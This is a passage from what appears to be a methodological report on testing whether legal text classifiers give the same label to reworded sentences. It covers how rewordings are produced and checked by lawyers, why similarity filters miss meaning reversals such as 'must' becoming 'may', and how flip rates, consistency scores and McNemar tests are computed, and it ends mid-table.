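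Some edits were much harder to detect than others. The average margin across the study's 13 measures was 0.333 for removing a negation and 0.241 for changing "doit" to "peut", but only 0.035 for swapping insurer and insured, even though that swap can reverse who has to pay. The last figure is rough because the set contained only 14 such swaps.

The prompted judge used the FrJUDGE marking scheme and gave edited sentences an average of 6.7 out of 10. Baral attributes this high score to the scheme, which counts a complete reversal as one error and deducts one point. In a separate comparison of prompts with the same model, the margin was 0.421 with the full scheme and 0.687 with a bare instruction that left out the error types. The judge also gave 4.7 when a duty became a permission but 8.0 when a permission became a duty, although both edits change the label for a classifier that labels duties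 and permissions.

JUDGEBERT was not among the measures in the study, so nobody yet knows whether training on expert marks would help it notice these edits.

### What this means for filtering paraphrases

A filter keeps a paraphrase if its similarity score is above some threshold. The average LexFlip reversal scores 98% of the way up BERTScore's range, so any threshold low enough to admit real paraphrases would admit most of these reversals too. The filter may also reject good plain-language rewordings, because they share few words with the originals.

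The lease clause shows how large this effect can be. The original and the softened version, which replaces "shall" with "should", share 27 of their 29 distinct words, a score of 0.93. The original and the careful plain version share 14 of 49, a score of 0.29. A filter based on shared words would keep the version whose legal force is in doubt and discard the one that preserves nearly all of the legal meaning. BERTScore is more tolerant of synonyms, so the gap would be smaller, but it should run in the same direction. Filtering by similarity can therefore leave a test set with some wrong labels and with paraphrases so close to their originals that they hardly test robustness.

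Bidirectional entailment looks like the better filter, but LexFlip shows only that the NLI model gives lower scores when the meaning changes. A filter must also accept rewordings that keep the meaning, and Baral lists the absence of such rewordings among the study's limits. The model gives a sentence paired with itself only 0.78, so it might reject many sound plain-language versions. NLI training data also commonly includes negations, quantifiers and opposites, so the model may be recognising a familiar type of edit and might do worse on, say, the loss of "and successors in title".

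The edits also differ from the mistakes that paraphrase software makes most often. Omission was the most common error in FrJUDGE, but no LexFlip edit removes a condition or an exception. Baral decided himself that each edit changes the legal meaning and did not ask lawyers to confirm it. His judgment is hard to dispute for "must" and "may" but easier to dispute for some of the 63 unclear cases.

It is unclear whether the figures carry over to English. BERTScore has a low margin because it averages over tokens, which works the same way in any language, so English versions probably share the weakness. The entailment result is less certain because it comes from a single multilingual model tested on French statutes. English also lacks as clean a pair as "doit" and "peut". Its statutes and contracts often use "shall", and the history of Rule 56 shows that experts can disagree about whether replacing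 that word changes the law. Lawyers would need to settle such cases before an English version of LexFlip could use them to score a measure. An English version would also need sentences from court opinions, since the overruling task depends on what a court does to a precedent and LexFlip contains only statutes.

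## How reworded test sets are made and checked

No automatic filter reliably separates sound legal rewordings from unsound ones, so the quality of a test set depends mainly on who or what writes the rewordings and who checks them.

### Ways to produce a rewording

The oldest method is word substitution, in which a program replaces single words with synonyms. Many of these programs are attacks, which try one substitute after another until the classifier's label changes. Word substitution takes little effort, but two words that are synonyms in one context may not be in another. *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (2023) includes an example from an Indian court case in which "failed to tell" became "faulted to tell". The original sentence already contained "companyld number" where the judge presumably wrote "could not", so the originals need checking too.

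Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four synonym-based attack methods on BERT, partly by having people judge individual substitutions. Between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. The rate is probably so high because an attack tries substitutions until the classifier's label changes, and changing the meaning is an easy way to change the label. Choosing synonyms without consulting the classifier should change the meaning less often, but it would still leave long, nested sentences as they are.

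Back-translation uses software to translate a text into another language and back. It changes grammar as well as vocabulary, but formal text usually stays formal. Legal terms can also change meaning when the other language has no exact counterpart. For instance, "shall" might become "soll" in German and return as "should", the same change that caused the trouble with Rule 56.

Small paraphrasing models learn from pairs of sentences with similar meanings and can reword thousands of sentences on an office computer. Some have settings for how much the new sentence may differ from the original in words, grammar and meaning. Small models tend to produce common phrasings. Most learned from everyday text, so they may not recognise a term of art.

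A large model can also change the register when prompted, which makes it the cheapest source of real plain-language rewordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used automatic paraphrasing because writing by hand was infeasible at its scale. The researchers prompted a model for five paraphrases of each benchmark question that preserved the meaning and avoided negations, then validated the results. Avoiding negations would be awkward in law, where "you do not have to pay for fair wear and tear" is often the clearest way to state an exception. Large models also tend to leave things out, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the Quebec insurance clauses.

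Even a fluent and apparently faithful rewording can put a label in doubt. For its test on overruling sentences, *BayesJudge* used a ready-made ChatGPT paraphraser, which turned "disapprove the decisions of the fourth district" into "disagree with the decisions of the fourth district". A decision that a higher court disapproves is no longer good law, but a court can disagree with another court's decision and leave it standing. A lawyer who saw only the new sentence might therefore reasonably answer "does not overrule". The paper's account of the experiment mentions no check on whether the labels still applied.

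Human writers are slower and more expensive, but they can consider the whole context and completely restructure a sentence. For *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026), trained experts simplified legislation, policy documents and other texts in three languages. They wrote a new version of each sentence beside the original in a spreadsheet, and annotators and translators cross-checked the work. This layout would suit a legal test set because a checker can quickly see which sentence has lost a condition. The texts themselves would be less suitable because Easy-to-Read versions deliberately leave out detail.

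### Existing pairs of formal and plain text

Researchers can use an existing collection that pairs legal text with a simpler version instead of writing new text. *Plain English Summarization of Contracts* (Manor and Li, 2019) presents an early English collection of 446 sections of contracts, such as terms of service, each with a short summary. The summaries come from two websites, TL;DRLegal and TOS;DR, whose volunteers don't need legal training. Sections average 106 words and summaries average 17.

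Manor, who had drafted contracts for a software company for three years, reviewed the summaries for quality. She rejected 369 of the TOS;DR summaries outright. Most repeated another summary of the same text (291) or quoted the contract exactly (63), while 24 contained opinions that the text didn't support and 20 only named the topic. These criteria are sensible for summaries, but none requires a summary to keep the clause's conditions and exceptions.

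Many of the accepted summaries don't keep the meaning of the original. One passage in Reddit's terms lets the company share information with service providers who need it for their work, under confidentiality rules, and excludes advertisers. The summary chosen as the best reads "Reddit shares data with third parties". According to a summary of Facebook's terms, the company can use "any of your stuff for any reason they want", although Facebook promises in the original to respect the audience a user has selected. Some summaries also add information. One includes a warning that Google's licence to use people's content continues after they leave the service, which isn't in the passage printed beside it.

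hakari-bench's *NanoRTEB / NanoLegalSummarization* now presents these pairs as a legal paraphrase task, in which a search system must find the clause that matches a summary. One summary mentions that a service may collect, use and share location data. The matching Apple clause adds that the data stays anonymous unless the user consents. Of the 200 summaries, 56 match more than one clause, and one matches eleven. A summary that fits eleven clauses is unlikely to be legally equivalent to all of them, because the clauses would then have to be equivalent to each other.

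Newer collections are much larger. Rabbani, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Decode the Law*, introduce SIMPLE-LAW, which has over 6,000 aligned pairs of original and simplified legal passages. They built it for simplification research and used it to compare how well language models simplify legal text. Their metrics include a measure of invented content and BERTScore, which barely changes when "must" becomes "may". To test a classifier on these pairs, a researcher would need to add labels and check them against both the original and simplified passages.

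In *LegalSim-PT*, Scalercio, Finatto and Paes (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify 2.2 million Brazilian legal documents. They kept a pair of original and simplified texts if the two had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the simplified version was easier to read by a standard formula and used fewer distinct words. This left 966,344 pairs, or 43.7%. The average document shrank from 628 words to 204.

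People checked only a tiny part of this collection. Two linguists and a law graduate assessed 40 documents, with one rating for each simplification. For preserving the main information, they gave an average of 4.7 out of 5 to a group with high similarity scores and 4.3 to a group near the cut-off. Among all the simplifications they rated, including those by two other models, shorter ones tended to get lower marks for content (a rank correlation of 0.43 between relative length and the mark). Even a mark of 5 would not guarantee that a label still applied, since the raters looked for essential omissions without a particular classification task in mind.

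### Why a simplification may not keep its label

A good simplification or summary gives readers what they are likely to need, so it may omit a detail that few of them need but that a label depends on. In other cases the label still applies, as with one section of the Pokémon GO terms in Manor and Li's collection. The section tells users that they accept the terms by using the service, and its summary begins "By playing this game, you agree to these terms". The label "contract by using" clearly applies to both.

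Another section allows the company to close an account "in our sole discretion and without prior notice", and gives examples such as a year of inactivity or suspected fraud. The summary says the company can delete a player's virtual goods if "you haven't played for a year, you mess up, or we mess up". It turns the examples into what looks like a complete list and omits the power to close the account. A classifier that detects terms allowing a company to end the contract at will should flag the original, but the summary contains little that would lead it to do so.

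Shortening a long document that has several labels can also remove the facts that support one of them. Suppose a 600-word account of a crime supports charges of both theft and trespass, and a 200-word version leaves out how the thief got in. The shorter version supports only the theft label, although most readers would call it a fair summary.

In *Simpler becomes Harder*, Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024) applied 11 models to existing pairs of standard and simplified sentences, mostly from news and Wikipedia, in English, German and Italian. The predicted label, such as topic or sentiment, differed between the two versions for about 20% of pairs on average and for up to 50% in the English news data. They expected the correct label to be the same for both versions but did not recheck it, which matters when interpreting these results.

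Anschütz and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the simplified texts may have changed some labels. The models' predictions also changed more often when the simplification was stronger, which would be expected if the models are fragile, but also if stronger simplification removes more content. Without new labels for the simplified texts, it is impossible to tell how much of the 20% is due to the models. Other kinds of rewriting can also change labels. In an earlier experiment that Anschütz and colleagues describe, software rewrote texts in the style of tweets, poetry or the Bible, and human readers found that many of the rewrites had changed the correct label.

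### Protecting the decisive words

One way to avoid this is to stop the software from changing the words that the legal meaning depends on. Karim (2026) did this in *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, a study of legal search. Each of its 299 legal test cases has three short statements in the style of a contract clause: an original, a near copy with a small edit that changes the meaning (such as "must not" for "must"), and a correct paraphrase. The search system should find the paraphrase and avoid the near copy.

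To test the system on new wording, Karim replaced words in all three statements using a fixed list of substitutions. A program then checked that the words distinguishing the original from the near copy were unchanged, character for character. For example, if the original has "30 days" and the near copy has "60 days", the program might allow "provide" to become "supply" but would reject any change to the numbers.

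Karim could safely reword only 194 of the 299 cases. The new statements had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the old ones, and he calls the rewording "deliberately mild". He adds that the check shows only that the differences between the statements survived, not that their whole meaning did. Even with such mild changes, the system ranked the correct paraphrase in its top ten for only 79% of the 194 cases when he reworded the query but not the stored documents, compared with 98% when he reworded both in the same way. He had trained the system on the original phrasings, so part of the drop probably reflects its familiarity with them.

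The method is safe because it changes so little, but this also limits what it can test. The 105 cases without a safe rewrite are probably those in which the decisive words are hardest to separate from the rest of the sentence. The method would also be unsuitable for some classification tasks. In an overruling sentence, for example, the decisive words are "overrule" and "disapprove", and the test is meant to show whether a classifier can recognize the overruling without them. A program that protected these words would produce correct labels but reveal almost nothing about that ability. Replacing them requires someone who can judge whether the new sentence still overrules the earlier case.

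### ParaNLU

The most careful example of this kind of judgement comes from outside law. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, built ParaNLU, a set of 1,000 everyday reasoning problems with 7,782 paraphrases written by people and 7,295 by models. In three quarters of the problems, the task is to decide whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For instance, a man is standing in front of a cashier, the conclusion is that he is smiling, and the new fact is that he got a discount. In the rest, the task is to choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events.

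They chose the problems to cover a wide range of difficulty. Half were easy and half hard according to an automatic filter, and within each half they sampled evenly across a model's levels of confidence in the correct answer. This mix differed from that of the original test sets, so they later weighted the results to correct for the difference.

Three crowdworkers each wrote three paraphrases per problem. They saw the whole problem but reworded only the new fact or the explanations. To encourage variety, a counter showed how many words their version shared with the original. A paraphrase had to keep the correct answer, avoid contradicting the rest of the problem and fit the same situation, but it didn't have to be strictly equivalent. For example, "the man saved 10% with a coupon" was acceptable for "the man got a discount" because the answer stayed the same, though in a contract the extra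 figure would matter a great deal.

One of the researchers checked every paraphrase in the context of its problem. A second researcher and two outsiders checked a sample of 100, and the four agreed well on which were valid (Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If all the workers delivered their full quota of 9,000, about 14% failed the check. The team also tried checking paraphrases with an entailment model but found it too strict.

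For the machine paraphrases, the team used a small paraphrasing model and a version of GPT-3, and checked the results by hand to the same standard. The people's versions were further from the originals in wording and meaning:

| Source of the problems | Word difference, machine | Word difference, human | Similarity, machine | Similarity, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-NLI (explanations) | 25.0 | 35.3 | 74.3 | 64.0 |
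| δ-SNLI (photo captions) | 24.1 | 34.4 | 76.3 | 67.4 |
| δ-ATOMIC (everyday events) | 30.4 | 36.9 | 66.7 | 58.7 |
| δ-SOCIAL (social norms) | 30.8 | 40.0 | 70.1 | 60.1 |

Srikanth and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that a model gets two wordings of one problem either both right or both wrong. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that they had fine-tuned on these tasks, scored around 0.9 on the human paraphrases. On three of the four sources (all but δ-SOCIAL), it was more consistent on machine paraphrases than on human ones, so a test with machine paraphrases alone would have made it look more robust. Part of this difference may come from missing context, because the models that wrote the paraphrases saw only the sentence to be reworded. A current model given the whole problem might write more varied paraphrases.

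Shortcuts in the wording explained only part of the inconsistency. The team trained a second model that saw only the new fact, and looked at the problems it got wrong, where an obvious shortcut was unlikely. The full model was still not fully consistent on these problems, with consistency between 0.84 and 0.94.

Consistency rose with the amount of pretraining, most quickly up to about 100 million tokens. It fell with more fine-tuning examples. With very few examples, the model gave the same answer to every problem, so it was perfectly consistent but right about half the time. The fall in consistency therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning is harmful.

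### A checking procedure for legal text

ParaNLU's validators knew the intended answer when they judged each paraphrase. Hiding the original label from validators would be safer for legal text, where a small change can be hard to notice. A reasonable procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the items. The sample should include rare labels and near misses such as "we decline to overrule", and the researchers should record how they drew it.
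2. Generate several rewordings of each item, preferably from more than one source and in more than one register. If a classifier fails on a single rewording, the cause may be an oddity of that sentence.
3. Have at least two lawyers label each rewording independently, without seeing the original text or its label. Some unaltered originals should be mixed in.
4. Measure how often the lawyers agree with each other and with the original label.
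5. Discard or mark the items whose label has changed or become unclear.
6. Publish the rejection rate for each label and each source of rewordings, along with every lawyer's individual answers.

Hiding the label matters because expectations affect how people read a sentence. A lawyer who knows that "we disagree with the fourth district" is supposed to overrule something will probably find that it does. The unaltered originals provide a baseline. If lawyers reject the official label for 6% of the originals and 8% of the rewordings, the rewording probably caused few of the rejections.

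This step needs adapting for the human rights task, because lawyers can't reliably reconstruct the court's decision from a summary of the facts. They could instead compare the rewording with the original and mark any missing fact that is relevant to the alleged violation.

The share of matching answers overstates agreement when one label is rare, because two lawyers who nearly always answer "no" will match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

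κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from how often each lawyer uses each label. Here are two invented sets of 100 sentences, with the disagreements split evenly between the lawyers:

| Set | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Disagree | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common label | 45 | 43 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
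| Rare label | 3 | 85 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

In the second set, the lawyers agree on only 3 of the 15 sentences that either of them flagged. Those labels would be a poor basis for testing a classifier, even though observed agreement is the same as in the first set.

Low agreement is common in legal annotation. According to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), many studies have only one annotator or don't report agreement at all. In that project, a co-author with legal training settled every disagreement. This makes sense for training data, which needs one label per text. In a robustness test it's better to mark disputed items and score them separately, because if lawyers can't agree on the right answer, a classifier that changes its answer hasn't clearly made a mistake.

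Items whose correct label has clearly changed can be relabeled and used to test whether a classifier detects a real change in legal meaning. Leaving them in with the old label would distort the results. If rewording changed the correct label of 10 sentences in 100 and nobody noticed, a classifier that classified all 100 reworded sentences correctly would score 90%.

Each annotator's answers are worth publishing because other researchers may want to measure agreement differently. The public version of FrJUDGE doesn't identify which student gave which mark, so Baral had to recalculate the students' agreement from the raw annotation files.

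### The effect of discarding hard items

Filtering out bad rewordings makes the remaining labels more reliable but can make the test too easy. Suppose a set has 300 correctly labelled rewordings, 200 easy and 100 hard, and a classifier gets 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy is 260/300, or 87%. If a cautious filter removes 80 of the hard ones, and the classifier still gets 70% of the other 20 right, its accuracy rises to 204/220, or 93%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

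Scalercio and colleagues think their similarity filter probably removed the most heavily shortened documents from LegalSim-PT. The share of pairs that passed all the filters also ranged from 21% to 68% across the six source collections, so the final mix of documents differs from the original.

Weighting can correct some of this, as it did for ParaNLU's deliberately uneven sample. In the invented example, counting each of the 20 remaining hard items five times brings the accuracy back to 87%. But this works only if those 20 resemble the 80 that were removed, and a similarity filter keeps the rewordings closest to their originals. Weighting can't help if a whole type of sentence has disappeared, like Karim's 105 cases. A better remedy is to give a rejected item to another writer before abandoning it, and to report how many items never received an acceptable rewording.

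### One model as both writer and judge

Because lawyers' time is expensive, researchers increasingly ask a language model to check the rewordings. If the same model wrote them, it is likely to miss its own mistakes. For example, a model that treats "disapprove" and "disagree" as synonyms when writing will probably do the same when checking. It may also favor rewordings in its own style and reject accurate ones by other writers.

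Using different models reduces the problem. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), a study of paraphrases that hide an author's style, used judges from both OpenAI and Google to limit the bias of any one model family. Scalercio and colleagues had two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B, assess the simplifications that Qwen had written. The two judges agreed well (a weighted kappa of 0.74), but both could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake about a legal term. On the group near the similarity cut-off, they gave average marks of 4.6 and 4.8 for preserving meaning, while the human raters gave 4.3. The human figure comes from only 20 documents, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

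Model judges are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Claude 3 Opus to write four paraphrases of the instructions given to model judges, and found that the judges' verdicts were not very consistent across the versions. Human annotators had checked the paraphrases by deciding whether each pair of instructions described the same evaluation task. This is more useful than judging how similar two texts are, and the equivalent check for legal texts is whether both should receive the same label.

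A model judge can still save time by sorting out obvious failures before the lawyers start. The researchers should also give the lawyers a random sample of the rewordings it rejected, to check whether it threw out good ones for being too different from the original.

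## How stability under rewording is measured

With a checked set of rewordings, a researcher can run a classifier on both versions of every text and compare the labels. Researchers can score this comparison in several ways, and the same classifier can look much more stable under one score than another.

### The invariance requirement

Write f(x) for the classifier's label for a text x, y(x) for the correct label, and x′ for the reworded text. The basic requirement is invariance:

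if y(x) = y(x′), then f(x) = f(x′).

The two texts don't have to be legally equivalent, as long as they have the same correct label.

Invariance is a special case of a more general rule proposed by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for a relation P between inputs that guarantees some relation Q between the correct outputs, and then require the model's own outputs to satisfy Q:

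P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For paraphrases, P is "these texts have the same correct label" and Q is "the labels are equal". Other choices of P give other tests. For example, if two bail applicants differ only in that one has a worse criminal record, the correct decision for that applicant cannot be more lenient. Fluri and colleagues ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with the records of 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one.

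Comparing a classifier's labels for a sentence and its paraphrase can reveal an error even when nobody knows the correct label. Suppose a classifier returns "overrules" for "we overrule *Smith*" and "does not overrule" for "*Smith* is no longer good law". If the two sentences should have the same label, at least one of these labels is wrong. But both might be right if the rewording changed the correct label.

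Consistent answers can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every sentence "does not overrule" never changes its answer under rewording. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found a milder form of this problem in models that answer questions about chest X-rays. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B changed its answer after rewording 9.4% of the time, and the smaller MedGemma-4B 18.2%. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model still gave its original answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one, so some of its stability probably came from not using the image. A third model, CheXagent, did worse than MedGemma-4B on both measures, so the trade-off between stability and use of the image isn't general. A legal test can guard against the problem by also counting how often the classifier's label changes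 when the correct label changes.

### Accuracy drop and flips

Suppose a classifier decides whether each of 100 sentences overrules a precedent, and a researcher rewords every sentence once without changing its correct label. These are invented results:

| | Reworded: right | Reworded: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original: right** | a = 64 | b = 11 | 75 |
| **Original: wrong** | c = 9 | d = 16 | 25 |
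| **Total** | 73 | 27 | 100 |

With N for the number of texts, the main measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (b − c) / N | 2 points |
| Flip rate | (b + c) / N | 20% |
| Right answers lost | b / (a + b) | 14.7% |
| Wrong answers corrected | c / (c + d) | 36% |
| Right in both wordings | a / N | 64% |

The classifier changes its label for 20 of the 100 sentences, but accuracy falls only from 75% to 73% because 9 of those changes correct an error and 11 introduce one. With more than two labels, the flip rate would also include changes from one wrong label to another, which don't affect accuracy.

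Counting prediction changes separately for each original label is also useful. If rewording changes a prediction from "overrules" to "does not overrule", a lawyer could cite a precedent that has been overruled, while the opposite change is more likely to make someone spend a few minutes checking.

This kind of cancellation happens in practice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 general-purpose language models paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Average accuracy across the wordings stayed within 7.3 points of accuracy on the original questions. They also compared each original answer with the model's most common answer across all wordings. On one set of mathematics problems, OpenAI GPT-4o's original answers and most common answers were equally accurate, but on 9.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. The paper's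 most striking figure, a 23% mismatch with no change in accuracy, comes from a test that grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so part of the mismatch may be moves between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

### Several rewordings of each text

A test with several rewordings of each text needs other measures. One is the consistency score that Srikanth and colleagues used for ParaNLU, which they call paraphrastic consistency (PC). It counts two wordings as consistent if both are right or both are wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, and E is the average over all problems, then

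PC = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on a test with five wordings of each text. If it gets every wording right for 80% of the texts and every wording wrong for the rest, PC is 1. If it gets four of the five wordings right for every text, PC is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

PC is hard to interpret without the accuracy, because its lowest possible value at accuracy A is 1 − 2A(1 − A). A PC of 0.91 is barely above the minimum of 0.905 for a classifier with 95% accuracy, but far above the minimum of 0.68 for one with 80% accuracy.

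The formula also overstates consistency when there are few wordings, because it counts each wording's agreement with itself. With k wordings per text, multiplying the subtracted term by k/(k − 1) corrects this. In the 100-sentence example, k is 2 and θ is ½ for the 20 sentences that flipped. The uncorrected formula gives 0.90 and the corrected one gives 0.80, which is one minus the flip rate.

Worst-case accuracy is stricter and counts a text as correct only if the classifier labels every wording of it correctly. The equivalent for flips is the share of texts for which at least one of k rewordings changes the label. This share grows with k. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of causing a flip, the share would be 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 14% for three rewordings, 23% for five and 40% for ten. Real flips tend to cluster on the same difficult texts, so the growth is usually slower, but figures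 from tests with different numbers of rewordings still aren't comparable. Sadanandan and Behzadan define their flip rate this way, although their main table gives the rate per paraphrase. On a sample of 500 questions, they found that the "any flip" rate ranked models in the same order as the share of wording pairs that got different answers. The choice of measure may therefore affect the reported figure more than the ranking of models by stability.

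Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model is right on at least one wording, as a sign of knowledge that it doesn't reliably use. This measure makes little sense for yes-or-no labels, because random guessing on five wordings would give at least one right answer 97% of the time.

### Changes in probability

The change in Brier score also captures losses of confidence that don't flip the label. If p and p′ are the probabilities before and after rewording, and y is the correct answer (1 or 0), the change is the average of

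(p′ − y)² − (p − y)².

Suppose rewording a sentence that overrules a case lowers the predicted probability of overruling from 0.95 to 0.55. The predicted label doesn't flip, but the squared error rises by 0.20. If the probability for another such sentence falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the label flips but the squared error rises by only 0.04. Some loss of confidence may be justified, though, if the rewording left out supporting facts.

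When the correct answer is unknown, Fluri and colleagues measure stability by the largest gap between the probabilities for any two paraphrases, max |pᵢ − pⱼ|. They call a gap above 0.2 a strong violation.

Flips that start from high confidence are the most worrying, because a user can't avoid them by double-checking borderline cases. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, and separated the flips by the classifier's original confidence. Paraphrasing flipped fewer than 1% of the confidently safe labels but 36 to 75% of the confidently unsafe ones. Some of the rates for unsafe labels are exactly 50% or 75%, which suggests that there were few confidently unsafe texts, but the difference is very large, and an overall flip rate would have hidden it.

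### What a small test set can show

The 2-point drop in the example could easily be due to chance. The standard way to check is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe for comparing two classifiers on the same texts. It works equally well for one classifier on two versions of each text. Only the texts that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right count. If rewording had no effect on accuracy in the long run, each of these changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. The test statistic is

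χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (11 − 9)² / 20 = 0.2,

which gives a p-value of 0.65. In other words, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about two thirds of the time. With 20 changes, the split would have to be at least 15 to 5, a drop of 10 points, to reach the usual 5% threshold. But a high p-value isn't evidence of stability. McNemar's test only compares losses with gains, and the classifier has still changed its label on 20 sentences.

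The version of the test can affect the conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with 21 children, seven of whom changed in one direction and one in the other. The formula above gives p = 0.034, while the exact version traditionally recommended for small samples gives 0.070. After comparing five versions in 9,595 scenarios, they advise against that exact version because it misses too many real differences. They recommend either the formula or the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For the 100 sentences, mid-p is 0.66.

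A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows how large the drop could plausibly be. The standard error of the drop is

SE = √{[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / N} = √(0.1996/100) ≈ 0.045.

The 95% interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 4.5 points, which runs from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of about 11. If the researcher had treated the originals and rewordings as two separate samples instead of as pairs, the standard error would have been 6.2 points.

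Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level:

smallest detectable drop = (1.96 + 0.84) σ / √N.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the change per text, about √0.20 in the example. A test with 100 texts can reliably detect only drops of 12.5 points or more, and one with 500 texts can detect drops of 5.6 points or more. Detecting a true drop of 2 points would take about 3,900 texts, more than the whole overruling dataset contains. Undersized tests are an old problem in language processing. Card and colleagues estimated that a popular test set with 147 items could detect only improvements of about 5.3 points or more, but papers claiming an improvement on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points.

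The flip rate is easier to measure than the accuracy drop, but it also needs an interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small test sets and found that the usual intervals, based on the normal distribution, were too narrow. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For simple proportions, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval for 20 flips in 100 texts runs from 13% to 29%. For no flips in 100 texts, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

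F1 needs a different method because it isn't an average over texts. Bowyer and colleagues use the observed counts to simulate plausible long-run rates of true and false positives and negatives, compute F1 for each simulation, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When the method is used to measure a drop in F1, the simulation should also keep each original text paired with its rewording.

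More rewordings per text don't make up for a shortage of texts. Five rewordings of each of 100 sentences give 500 results, but a classifier that fails on one version of a sentence is more likely to fail on the others. If all five versions always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be only 100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related items. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors are too small when there is little data, and that a Bayesian model of the clusters works better.

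### Average rewordings, worst rewordings and new populations

An average-case robustness test draws rewordings without looking at the classifier's answers, and estimates how often a typical rewording changes the answer. What counts as typical depends on who or what wrote the rewordings. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's medical test, replacing words with synonyms changed the answer in 6 to 8% of cases, and restructuring sentences changed it in 10 to 15%. Small changes to the phrasing of questions about whether a finding was present, such as replacing "is there X?" with "is there any sign of X?", changed it in 25 to 35%. The average depends on the mix of these rewordings, so it's best to report each type separately.

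An adversarial test searches for the rewording that most changes the classifier's output. If S(x) is the set of acceptable rewordings of x, the classifier fails on x if any member of S(x) changes the label. The search can find rare failures that random sampling would miss. Fluri and colleagues showed this with the chess program Leela, which scores positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating the board shouldn't change the score. The score changed by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of random positions, compared with 0.09% of positions found by a search that favoured inconsistent ones, although the search found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling did. In their experiment on human rights cases, rewording the fact with the most weight in the classifier changed the label much more often than rewording a random fact.

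An adversarial failure rate matters more when someone has a reason to avoid a label, such as a company that wants to hide an unfair term from a consumer organisation's classifier. It doesn't predict how often ordinary users will encounter errors. As with synonym attacks, the adversarial search tends to select faulty paraphrases.

A population test uses new texts from a different source, for example letters from tenants instead of court opinions. The texts aren't paired, so a researcher can't count flips or use McNemar's test, and has to compare accuracy on two separate samples. A lower score on the letters could be due to their wording, but also to different legal problems, missing facts or a different mix of labels. Rewording the letters as well would help isolate the effect of wording, and would show whether a flip rate measured on court opinions also holds for letters. It may not, since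 one fine-tuned medical model in PSF-Med had a flip rate of 4.2% on data from a Boston hospital, 7.5% on data from Valencia and 8.5% on data from Hanoi, though the questions also came from different sources.

### Control conditions

Rewording doesn't cause every flip. Prompted language models can give different answers to the same input, so a test should include repeated runs on identical text. Fluri and colleagues asked each forecasting question four times in the same words and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had seen with paraphrases. A fine-tuned classifier normally returns the same label for the same text, but two copies trained from different random starting points may disagree, so it's worth repeating the comparison on several copies.

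A test of plain-language rewording also needs a same-register paraphrase of each text. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether the classifier has trouble with ordinary English or with any change at all. Suppose these are the flip rates for one set of texts:

| Version of the text | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Original, run a second time | 1% |
| Formal paraphrase | 12% |
| Plain-language rewording | 20% |

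More than half of the flips would then occur even if the text stayed formal, and switching to plain language would add 8 points. Some of those 8 points might not be due to register, because plain versions usually change more words and split more sentences. Ideally, the formal paraphrases would differ from the originals about as much as the plain ones do.

The last control estimates how many rewordings changed the correct label. Suppose lawyers recheck the 100 overruling sentences and find six such rewordings. In five, the classifier's label changed too, so the scoring counted a correct answer as an error. In the sixth, the classifier kept the old label, and the scoring wrongly counted it as correct.

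| Result | All sentences | Correct label changed | Remaining |
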